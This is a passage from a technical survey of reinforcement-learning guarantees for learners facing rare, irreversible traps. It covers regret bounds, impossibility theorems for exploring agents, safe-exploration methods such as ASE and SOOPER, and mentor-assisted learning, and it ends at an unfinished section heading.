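In simulations of the taxi problem, UCRL's regret grew linearly when the list of states included unreachable ones, while TUCRL learned as expected. In a problem with three states, TUCRL's regret rose in jumps that came further and further apart, one each time the algorithm restored a transition and explored. Fruit and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. They used confidence intervals 20 to 100 times narrower than those in their theory, so the simulations illustrate the method but do not test its guarantee.

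According to its paper, TUCRL learns efficiently in any finite environment without prior knowledge, but its regret bound assumes that from every state the learner can reach, some policy leads back to the starting state. Environment A meets this condition because nothing there leads to the trap, while B violates it because the learner can enter the trap and cannot return. A learner that has never entered the trap cannot tell whether it is in A or B, so it cannot check the assumption.

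Fruit and colleagues call the assumption fairly common in practice, since any problem with resets satisfies it. But if we make it about a machine that cannot be reset, we ignore the possibility of a permanent loss.

### A hidden prize and a hidden trap

Fruit and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using an environment in which the rare transition leads to a better state. In state x, action d gives a reward of ½ and stays in x. Action b gives no reward and leads with probability ε to state y, where the learner can get a reward of 1 at every step. The best policy is to repeat b until it leads to y if ε is positive, and to always take d if ε is zero.

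They prove that no algorithm can meet both of the following requirements:

- For every positive ε, the expected regret stays below T/6 once T exceeds some fixed power of 1/ε, times a constant.
- For ε = 0, the expected regret eventually stays below some fixed power of log T, times a constant.

The proof counts how often the learner tries b when ε is zero. Each try then adds half a unit of regret. For a positive ε, the learner behaves the same way until it reaches y. If it has tried b at most 1/ε times, it has at least a one-third chance of not having reached y (for ε up to 0.1), and in that case it has lost at least T/2, so its expected regret is at least T/6. To meet the requirement for positive ε, the learner must therefore try b more than 1/ε times within a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/ε. Its number of tries then grows at least like a power of T, and so does its regret when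 ε is zero.

A learner that keeps its regret to log T when ε is zero can try b about 2 log T times, so it needs about 10²¹⁷ steps to try b 1,000 times. A learner that tries b √T times needs a million steps. TUCRL behaves like the second learner, but its regret grows like √T.

Now suppose that y is a trap that gives no reward, and everything else is unchanged. Until the learner reaches y, it observes the same things as if y held a prize, so it makes the same choices. Any learner that finds the prize efficiently must keep trying b without limit, so the probability that it ends up in the trap approaches 1. With two states and two actions, TUCRL tries b on the order of 500 times in the first million steps and 5,000 times in the first 100 million. If ε is one in 1,000, the probability of reaching y within 5,000 tries is over 99 per cent, whether y holds the prize or is the trap.

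A learner that drops an unseen transition to a prize loses at most 1 per step, and it can stop the loss at any time by trying the action again. If the transition leads to a trap instead, the learner uses a dangerous action as though it were safe, and the resulting loss is permanent.

Keeping the transition doesn't help an optimistic algorithm, because the algorithm assumes that the unvisited state gives the maximum reward and tries to reach it. If the algorithm is instead given a reward of zero for that state, it assumes the lowest probability of reaching it that is consistent with the data, which is zero if the transition has never been observed.

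### Comparing only with what is still possible

Regret in B is linear because the comparison policy never enters the trap. One response is to change the comparison. In *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions*, Ortner studies environments in which each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The learner knows this, so no transition is rare, but a wrong action can still lead to a part of the environment that the learner cannot leave. Ortner considers it fair to compare the learner, at each step, with the best it could do in the connected part where it currently is.

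His algorithm begins by trying every action it can reach. By his measure, getting stuck adds at most a fixed amount to the regret, equal to the number of states times the total number of actions across all states. The work-or-rest machine with p = 1 has two states and two actions in each, so the extra regret is at most 8. Yet the algorithm wrecks the machine almost at once and, compared with resting, loses about 500,000 over a million steps.

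Cohen and colleagues' theorem on agents that must keep exploring shows that a learner can be forced into a trap even when it is compared only with the best it can still do from its current position. The theorem requires the agent to approach the best value still available in every environment that a computer could describe, which is called asymptotic optimality. Value means discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Sublinear regret demands much more, since the agent must eventually do as well as it could have done from the beginning.

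The theorem relies on the paper's "No Heaven Assumption", that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. Environment A breaks this assumption if 1 is the highest possible reward, but satisfies it if rewards of 2 are conceivable. Under the assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. It becomes inaccessible when such situations stop recurring. In environment B, a learner outside the trap can always try work, which leads to the trap with probability p, so the trap remains accessible until the learner enters it.

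The main step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that a situation keeps recurring, but that the agent carries out some plan there only a finite number of times, say seven.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the true one until the agent has carried out the plan eight times, and that pays the maximum reward forever after that. A computer could describe this environment too, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
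3. The agent never carries out the plan an eighth time, so the two environments give it the same history. In the imagined one, it keeps passing up a value of 1, while its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

This covers one-step plans. The proof extends to longer plans by induction. By the same argument, an agent that carries out all but the last step of a plan infinitely often must also take the last step infinitely often.

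If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent infinitely often carries out a plan that could destroy it. Each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε > 0, so its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

In the proofs by Fruit and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, an efficient or optimal learner has to repeat an action because the next try might lead somewhere much better. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, this better outcome could come after any number of tries of any plan, so the learner has to try every plan.

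A version of the theorem also holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. With such an agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of all steps.

The theorem leaves open whether the agent is destroyed or "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues use that word for an agent whose destruction has become inaccessible. They acknowledge that it would be an odd word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ability before self-destruction became impossible. Their example is mental hospitals, which recognise that a patient can use even a pen for self-harm.

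This reading is plausible for such agents, but the theorem doesn't establish it. An engineer might redesign a machine so that it could no longer wreck itself, which would make destruction inaccessible without any loss. An event can also count as inaccessible while still being possible. If the danger of each opportunity falls towards zero, no fixed ε applies to all of them, and the agent may still be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues note that destruction, under some formal definitions, could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that have little to do with incapacity.

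### Fewer environments

Another response is to keep the usual measure of regret but guarantee low regret in fewer environments. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, assume that every environment is communicating. They call a learner "no-regret" if its regret is sublinear in every communicating environment of a given class, so a no-regret learner in this sense has no guarantee about its regret in B.

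One paper studies what happens when a learner that has already found a good policy goes back to exploring. It proves that algorithms with a doubling rule like that of UCRL2 can have linear regret over these periods, measured from when the algorithm drops the good policy. In a test run, the periods of poor play kept getting longer. A different stopping rule makes the regret over these periods logarithmic for some classes of environments. In a communicating environment, the learner loses reward during the long periods but can make up for it in the long run. If the action being retried had a hidden trap, each long period would repeatedly expose the learner to it.

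A regret guarantee for a given T requires an upper limit on the diameter. Knowing that the diameter is finite, so that every state can be left, is not enough. Suppose that a learner can escape from the trap in B with probability θ at each step. The environment is then communicating for every positive θ, but if θ is one in a trillion, a learner that enters the trap will almost certainly still be there a million steps later, and its regret over that period will be much the same as with a permanent trap.

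Fruit and colleagues raise a related problem for two published methods that sample possible environments from a prior distribution. A typical continuous prior gives zero probability to environments with impossible transitions, so every sampled environment is communicating. But transition probabilities can still be arbitrarily close to zero, so the difference in long-run value between two states under the best policy has no upper limit. The regret bounds for both methods depend on such a limit.

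The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also depends on the breadth of the class. Its proof uses environments that give the maximum reward forever, but only after some number of tries, which could be eight or eight million. If an agent's designers could rule out all such environments, the agent would no longer have to try everything. But they could not justify ruling them out just because the reward hasn't appeared yet.

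### A lower standard

The remaining option is to give up optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability and maximises its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to this step never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9.

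At the first step, trying the uncertain action has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe one, so some exploration is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, the chance that the action will ever succeed is about one in 103. One more try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so it is no longer worthwhile. If the action starts to succeed at step 200, an agent that has stopped exploring never discovers this and loses half a unit per step forever.

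Such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. Whether a Bayesian agent is as careful about traps depends on its prior.

One can also lower the standard by comparing the learner with a policy known to be safe. If that policy is to always rest, a learner that always rests has no regret in either A or B and never enters the trap. The comparison policy can also be a mentor's, as it is for the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose. This kind of guarantee ensures only that the learner does about as well as the comparison policy. In A, a learner that always rests meets the standard perfectly but earns half of what it could have.

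## Guarantees that rest on prior knowledge of the environment

An engineer who knows that a machine cannot have a one-in-a-billion fault doesn't need to test for one. Such knowledge shrinks the class of environments that a guarantee has to cover. Once that class excludes arbitrarily small risks of catastrophe, the impossibility theorems no longer apply. The guarantee is only as reliable as the knowledge, so it matters what the learner has to assume and whether its own observations could ever have supported that assumption.

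### A floor under the probabilities

The most direct assumption is a known minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.001, the chance that a possible transition does not appear in n trials of an action is at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. About 3,000 trials of one action in one state without the transition therefore rule it out with 95 per cent confidence.

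An environment usually has many state-action pairs, and the learner could miss a rare transition at any of them. If 1,000 pairs each had a hidden transition that occurs with probability 0.001, a test with 3,000 samples per pair would miss about 50 of those transitions. To keep the total chance of missing any below 5 per cent, the learner can allow a 0.005 per cent chance of a miss at each pair, which takes about 9,900 samples per pair. The number of samples needed per pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

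In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) proved a PAC guarantee for goals without a deadline in any finite environment, using a known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. Their learner also knows the starting state, the available actions, and upper limits on the number of states and actions per state, and it can restart its simulated runs. The difficult step is recognising when a run is staying within a set of states that it need never leave. They prove that if a run has lasted 3i³ steps, for a large enough i, the states and actions it has used more than i times very probably form such a set.

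The guarantee is sound but useless in practice. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calculated that for a model with 272 states, the algorithm needs about 10³³⁸ steps before it first updates an estimate. At one step per nanosecond, only about 10²⁶ steps would fit in the age of the universe. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) is a complete rewrite of the original paper, published ten years later. It fixes several errors, some of which came from the learning method the original built on, but leaves a better treatment of rare events to future work.

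Ashok and colleagues' algorithm counts how often each action has led to each next state, and applies the 0.999ⁿ calculation to every state-action pair. It divides the permitted error among possible transitions as well as pairs. With a floor of 0.001 on transition probabilities, an action can have at most 1,000 possible next states, so each transition in the example gets an error of 5 in 100 million, and the requirement rises to about 16,800 samples per pair. The algorithm also recalculates in rounds, halving the permitted error each time so that the errors of all rounds sum to at most the total. Each halving adds about 690 samples per pair to the requirement.

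The algorithm uses these counts to compute an interval for the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. Suppose one of five uses of an action reached the goal and the other four reached a dead end. At an error probability of 10 per cent, the observed shares may be off by up to 0.48, so the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.32. The upper bound on success therefore falls from 1 to 0.68, while the lower bound stays at 0. If the true probability of success is one half, 500 samples narrow the interval to roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

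The user can stop the algorithm at any time and get an interval that is correct with the guaranteed probability, but the interval may still run from 0 to 1. In tests on 16 models, with 30 minutes for each, the interval ran from 0 to 1 for five models, was narrower than 0.1 for six, and had a width between 0.17 and 0.87 for the other five.

Ashok and colleagues repeated the tests with the number of possible next states for each state and action also known. All 16 intervals were then narrower than 0.1. Once the learner has seen every possible result of an action, it can stop looking for hidden ones. In environments A and B, the learner could use this number to determine whether the suspect action can lead to a trap. If the action has one possible result in A and the learner has seen it, there is no unseen result that could be a trap.

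Someone who knows all the transition probabilities can simulate the rare transitions on purpose. In a model with 17.7 million states, Brázdil and colleagues changed one parameter from 0.9999 to 0.0001, which made some important states hard to reach. A method that drew next states according to their probabilities then took 67 seconds instead of 11. Two methods that chose next states in other ways did not slow down.

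A minimum transition probability often comes from the way a system works. Ashok and colleagues say that it is easy to read off from models written in a common modelling language, and that chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates. Observations can refute a proposed minimum but can't confirm it, because a transition with a much lower probability would probably not have appeared. If the proposed minimum is 0.001 and a trap has a probability of one in a million, a learner that takes 3,000 samples will miss the trap 99.7 per cent of the time and declare the action safe.

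A floor also solves only the problem of rarity. A learner with one machine would have to run that machine to collect the same 3,000 samples, and if the danger is real, the machine has at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving.

### How long a record has to be

Other methods assume a time scale instead of a probability. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm for temporal-logic goals. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in a number of steps T and the usual quantities. The algorithm treats a state as known after enough visits and merges all unknown states into one. It then looks for a policy that, within T steps, will probably either reach the part of the environment where the goal is secure or visit an unknown state.

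The guarantee compares the policy's chance of success within T steps with the best chance given unlimited time. These can be close only if T is long enough for a good policy to finish. In the earlier pair of environments, the right action leads from g to the good state h with probability p, so repeating that action reaches h within T steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is one in a million, T must be about 3 million for this probability to reach 95 per cent. Anyone who supplies an adequate T therefore also supplies information about p.

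Even an adequate T isn't enough if the learner has the wrong list of possible transitions. Fu and Topcu's proof requires the learned model to have the same possible transitions as the true environment, and they state that the learner must have identified these by the time all states are known. A rare trap like the one in B can make this false. Perez and colleagues accordingly describe the method as needing to know in advance which transitions are possible.

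Perez and colleagues remove this requirement by using a different time scale, the ε-recurrence time. Once a policy is fixed, the environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some such set at least twice. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest of these values over all policies that depend only on the current state.

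If a machine that always runs has a risk p of being destroyed at each step, the only such set is the destroyed state. With ε = 0.05 and p equal to one in a million, the recurrence time is about 3 million steps. A learner that knows the recurrence time is at most 10,000 steps can infer that the risk of running is either zero or at least about 0.0003 per step.

This assumption is more lenient than a lower bound on all the transition probabilities, since it allows rare transitions that the learner faces only once. Suppose a rocket launch has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in an explosion and otherwise puts the rocket in orbit, where it stays. The recurrence time is a few steps, because the rocket is soon either permanently in orbit or destroyed. A learner that never finds out an explosion is possible overestimates its chance of success by only one in a billion.

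Perez and colleagues' algorithm learns every transition probability to within ε divided by the product of T and the number of states. A trap that these estimates miss would have less than an ε chance of catching the machine within T steps. If the learner faced that trap repeatedly, the machine would not have settled after T steps, so T would not be the recurrence time. The returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

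The experiment used a grid with a trap, 12 states and four actions, and set T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The theory requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The guarantee then allows the policy to fall up to 30 percentage points short of the best, but every observed run produced an optimal policy. A run took about 40 minutes. The trap was not hard to find, so the experiment did not test how the algorithm handles rare dangers.

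A minimum transition probability implies an upper bound on the recurrence time, but usually a loose one. For a two-state machine with a minimum probability of 0.001 and ε = 0.05, Perez and colleagues' formula gives about 15 million steps, while a machine that runs until it breaks has a recurrence time of about 3,000 steps. The formula grows exponentially with the number of states because it has to cover an environment in which the only way to visit every state is to follow one exact path. With ten states, it gives about 7 × 10³¹ steps.

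A learner can't determine the recurrence time from a clean record. If the machine always runs, the recurrence time is one or two steps in A and about 3/p in B, so a learner that could measure it from a clean record could tell A from B. Similarly, Ashok and colleagues say that Fu and Topcu's method needs the mixing time, and that computing this is at least as hard as computing the answer the user wants.

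### Evidence from similar places

If an action is too dangerous to try, a learner may be able to try a similar one. Suppose a machine's temperature is 60 degrees at speed 50, damage begins above 90 degrees, and each extra unit of speed adds at most 2 degrees. Every speed up to 65 is then safe. If the learner tries speed 60 and measures 70 degrees, every speed up to 70 is safe. The learner can keep extending the range this way, using only speeds it has already shown to be safe.

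The limit of 2 degrees per unit of speed is a smoothness assumption. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* describes earlier methods by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and others that also assume smoothness. They use Gaussian processes, which predict a quantity at an unmeasured point from nearby measurements, with more uncertainty at points further away. The learner acts only where even the worst plausible prediction is safe. These methods address irreversibility, but they assume that an action in a given state always has the same true result, so rare transitions cannot occur in their models.

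The paper's own algorithm, ASE, allows chance. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer tells the learner which results correspond on the two ropes, so that falling off one matches falling off the other. The designer also supplies a limit Δ on how much the probabilities differ:

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ,

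where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ on one rope, and α(s′) is the matching next state on the other.

Similarity alone would leave a small risk of a fall on the high rope, because Δ can be greater than zero. ASE rules out this risk by using τ, a known lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. If enough practice shows that a certain step never leads to a fall on the low rope, and Δ is at most τ/4, then the probability of a fall on the high rope is at most τ/4. This is less than τ, so the probability must be zero.

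The learner starts with a set of states and actions that it knows to be safe and within which it can move freely. It adds an action at the edge of this set only when it has established, from similar actions it has already tried, that there is a safe way back. It expands the set mainly in the direction of the policy it hopes to use. The proof that the learner also ends up near the best safe policy requires assuming that every step of a return path has a close enough match inside the current safe set. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may seem stringent.

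In return, the learner is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, never to take a dangerous action, however long it runs and without any resets. This is possible because δ is the chance that the learner is wrong about which transitions exist. If it is right, no sequence of chance events can take it out of the safe set.

In two simulated environments, ASE and the other cautious learners reached no unsafe states. Three learners without safety restrictions averaged between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states, even though they also used the analogies. The experimenters defined which states were similar, so the results show that ASE uses this information well but don't show that a learner could find it unaided.

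The method can fail when a dangerous state has no similar neighbour. For example, a rover might explore a field of 10,000 squares, one of which covers an old mine shaft and has a 1 in 500 chance of giving way at each crossing. The designer correctly sets τ at 0.001 and assumes that adjacent squares differ by at most τ/4, which is true everywhere except around the shaft. After 10,000 safe crossings of an adjacent square, the rover classifies the covered square as safe too. If it then crosses that square 500 times, it has about a 63 per cent chance of falling in.

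If the designer had allowed for the possibility that this square was different, the rover would never have entered it and would have stayed out of the shaft. But it would also have stayed off solid ground that had no similar neighbour, even if the only route to its goal crossed that ground.

The rover can compare squares it has already crossed, and each match makes the similarity assumption more plausible. But an exception that affects one square in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing among 1,000 randomly chosen squares. Ruling out a rare kind of place therefore presents the same difficulty as ruling out a rare event over many runs. To check the covered square itself, someone would have to drive over it, which the assumption was meant to avoid.

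### A policy to fall back on

Sometimes the prior knowledge is a policy that acts safely. For example, a cautious policy may drive a racing car around an obstacle slowly but reliably, and a learner can try to improve on it while keeping it ready to take over. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into an algorithm called SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The cautious policy may come from a simulator or recorded data.

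Each undesirable event has a cost, and the expected discounted cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d. Before each action a in a state s, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if it took the action and then handed over to the cautious policy. It goes ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where t is the number of steps so far, γ is the discount factor and Q is the pessimistic estimate. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. To calculate Q, SOOPER uses its current model of the environment and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

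SOOPER improves its own policy inside the learned model. Handing over to the cautious policy ends the simulated run, and the learner receives the lowest reward that the cautious policy could plausibly earn from that point. This rewards the learner for continuing whenever it can do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting parts of the environment where the model is uncertain, and these visits make the model more accurate. Later estimates of Q can be lower as a result, so the cautious policy has to take over less often.

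Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget. Their regret bound after N episodes is on the order of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures the most the learner could find out about the dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode against the best policy within the budget goes to zero.

Besides a cautious policy, the proof requires the dynamics to be smooth, with known limits on how fast they vary, and the rest of each movement to be Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. With Gaussian noise, the chance of exceeding five standard deviations in a given direction is about one in 3.5 million, and the learner can calculate this without seeing such a deviation. A machine that behaves normally except for a one-in-a-million collapse doesn't fit this assumption about noise. Wendl and colleagues say they could allow a somewhat wider class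 of noise, but its extreme deviations must still be about as rare as Gaussian ones.

The cautious policy also has to work from any state in which the learner might hand over control. Switching off the engine is a safe policy for a helicopter on the ground but not for one in the air. The paper therefore assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best policy that meets the budget.

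Because the budget is discounted, it can permit an accident that is certain to happen, provided it happens late enough. If destruction has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99, destruction at step 300 counts for only about 0.05. The budget also applies to each episode separately, so a budget of 0.01 over 1,000 episodes permits ten accidents on average, or more if they come late in the episodes. Wendl and colleagues list two extensions as future work: limits on the probability of entering particular states, and learning in a single run without resets.

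In simulation, the experimenters trained cautious policies under altered dynamics and let SOOPER continue learning under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks, and its reward was about equal to or higher than that of the other methods that did so. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it stayed within the budget throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

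These results are encouraging for costs that occur often enough to measure. The implementation used a set of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so it did not follow the theory exactly. In simulation, the usual estimate of a policy's cost came from 128 runs, and a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about an 88 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

A clean record cannot establish that the cautious policy will always be safe, just as it cannot for any other policy. Better evidence might come from the machine's design, such as a stop that physically prevents the harmful movement. Without such evidence, the learner has the same problem with its old, cautious policy as with its new one.

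### Weighing possible environments

A learner may be unwilling to rule out any environment but still regard some as more likely than others. A Bayesian learner expresses this in the weights of its prior and adjusts them as it observes. The earlier example of two engineers showed that different priors can lead to opposite conclusions from the same clean record. More data do not bring the two closer together in relative terms. After a million clean trials, three possible priors for p give the following:

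| Prior for p | Expected p | Catastrophe in the next 10 million trials | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 in 1 million | 91% | certain |
| each order of magnitude from 10⁻¹² to 1 equally likely | 1 in 13 million | 18% | certain |
| one half on p = 0, the rest uniform | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1 million |

With the uniform prior, the expected p after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). With half the prior weight on p = 0, it is 1/(n + 2)². The engineers' estimates therefore differ by a factor of n + 2, which grows with every clean trial and reaches about a million after a million trials. A single catastrophe would make their beliefs identical, because it would rule out p = 0, and the two priors agree about everything else.

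The last column matters for an objective with no time limit. Under a prior that gives no weight to p = 0, catastrophe is certain with unlimited use, however many clean trials have been observed. If the prior puts half its weight on p = 0, the probability of ever having a catastrophe shrinks with each clean trial. An engineer might defend one of these priors using knowledge of how the machine works or how often similar machines have had hidden faults.

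A learner with a prior can choose its actions by posterior sampling, a popular method in which it draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. This needs little computation when the prior is a short list of small environments, and it works well if mistakes are recoverable. The learner loses some reward after a wrong draw, but it finds out that the environment was wrong and gives it less weight.

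The same method can be disastrous in environments with traps. In the earlier example, the machine's fast mode earns 1 per step and its slow mode earns one half. Suppose the learner gives a 10 per cent weight to an environment in which the fast mode is harmless and 90 per cent to one in which it destroys the machine at once. Whenever the learner draws the dangerous environment, it uses the slow mode and learns nothing about the fast one, so its weights don't change. After 44 draws, there is a 99 per cent chance that it has drawn the harmless environment at least once and tried the fast mode, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the machine.

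A learner that maximised its expected reward under the same prior would never do this, because trying the fast mode gives an expected long-run average reward of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying in slow mode. The disaster comes from acting on one sampled environment at a time, even though the learner's weights already account for the risk.

Exactly maximising expected reward avoids such mistakes, but the calculation can be intractable when there are traps. A version of 3SAT, the logic puzzle that Moldovan and Abbeel used, shows why. In a puzzle with 100 clauses, each clause stands for one possible environment, and all are equally likely. The learner sets the puzzle's statements to true or false one at a time. In each clause's environment, the machine becomes permanently safe as soon as a choice satisfies that clause, and it is destroyed at the end if none does.

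Until the machine becomes safe, the learner sees the same thing in every environment that is still possible, so its plan amounts to one list of choices. The machine's chance of survival is the share of clauses that the list satisfies. If the puzzle has a solution, the machine always survives under the best plan. Otherwise, it survives at most 99 per cent of the time under any plan. A planner that always came within less than half a percentage point of the best chance would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. The same reasoning applies to any number of clauses, so coming within a small fraction of 1/(number of environments) of the best chance is NP-hard, even when every action in each environment has a fixed result.

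This applies to the hardest cases. With only two possible environments, as in the example of the fast and slow modes, the calculation takes one line.

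## Guarantees that rest on a mentor

An engineer must specify a prior or a minimum transition probability before the learner starts, whereas a mentor can supply knowledge later by telling the learner what to do in its current situation. A mechanic who has seen another machine of the same type destroyed, or who understands why its fast mode is dangerous, can tell the learner to stay in slow mode, so that it avoids the accident without ever having had one.

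Records from environments A and B look alike unless they include an accident. A mentor's answers add to the record, and they can differ between A and B even when nothing has gone wrong. If the mentor says "fast" in A and "slow" in B, the learner can distinguish the two environments with one question, whatever p is. Without a mentor, the learner would need millions of samples if p were one in a million, even with a generative model.

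### Knowing when to ask

A learner that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor, but the mentor then makes every decision. If there are only a few situations, the learner can ask once in each and copy the answer from then on. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that this fails in a complex environment, where the same situation almost never occurs twice. The learner then has to judge which of the mentor's earlier answers apply to a new situation.

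Plaut and colleagues study this problem in a model where the only aim is to survive. At each step, the learner observes an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy. As before, the payoffs are chances of survival and are multiplied over all T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was.

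To let old answers carry over, the model assumes "local generalization". Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and let μ(x, y) be the chance of surviving the step when the input is x and the action is y. For some fixed L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. For example, suppose the input is a temperature and L is 0.001 per degree. If the learner is at 70 degrees and uses the answer the mentor gave at 72, it lowers its chance of surviving the step by at most 0.2 percentage points.

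### Many small risks

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, the learner's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. A regret of 1 means that the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is certain not to.

In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into f(T) equal sections, and in each section a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the section's borders, but the chance of surviving it falls steadily to 1 − L/(2f(T)) in the middle, at the steepest rate local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at every border, the learner can't use the right action in one section to infer the right action in the next. The mentor knows the right action in every section and always survives.

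Suppose L is 1, there are about 31,600 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in one million steps. It has no information about at least 30,600 of the sections, and in those it chooses wrongly half the time on average. A wrong choice carries a risk of at most one in 63,000, and one in 126,000 on average. But the learner makes about 484,000 wrong choices, so its chance of surviving them all is about 2 per cent. With 10,000 questions in 100 million steps and one million sections, its chance is about four in a million.

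The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps, T. If there were no more sections than questions, the learner could ask once in each and never have to guess. If there were as many sections as steps, the learner would have to guess almost everywhere, but its mistakes would do too little harm. Even if it chose wrongly at every step, its chance of survival would be at least (1 − L/(2T))ᵀ, which is about 61 per cent for L = 1. Plaut and colleagues use roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of questions, which grows faster than the number of questions and more slowly than T.

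The worst case depends on T, just as the choice of p depended on N. If the number of sections stayed at 1,000 as T grew, a learner that asked roughly √T questions would eventually ask in every section. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible mentor for a given T.

### A mentor whose policy can be learned

The mentor in this proof has a policy with tens of thousands of unrelated parts. Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. They measure richness by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Policies of the form "work below some temperature and rest above it" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them rests at one temperature and works at a higher one. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension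 is f(T), which has no upper limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated on a few values. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a good learner. The temperature policies don't have a finite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing a temperature halfway between the highest at which the mentor is known to work and the lowest at which the mentor is known to rest.

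For two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
3. At other steps, it draws a policy with a probability proportional to its weight and notes the action that this policy proposes.
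4. It searches its stored answers for a nearby input at which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. If it does find one, it takes the proposed action.

The reweighting, a standard method called Hedge, limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps at which the learner's action differs from the mentor's. The search for a nearby answer limits the loss from each mistake, because the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation. The regret is at most the number of mistakes times the largest loss from a single mistake.

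With inputs in one dimension, the regret is of order T^(−1/3) and the number of questions is of order T^(5/6), up to logarithms. If L is 1 and one ignores constants and logarithms, the bounds come to:

| Steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

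The total risk is lower for the longer run because the learner knows T in advance and, when T is larger, requires stored answers to be closer and asks many more questions in total. Within any one run, the risk still builds with each step.

These bounds depend on L rather than on a minimum transition probability, because the learner never estimates a danger from its own clean record. If the mentor's answer at one input is certain to be fatal at another only 0.01 away, L is at least 100. The 1 per cent in the first row then becomes 100 per cent, so the bound for a million steps guarantees nothing. If L has no limit, a single mistake can be fatal, so the learner must make none. Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every mistake is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and random inputs.

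### Earning rewards in a single life

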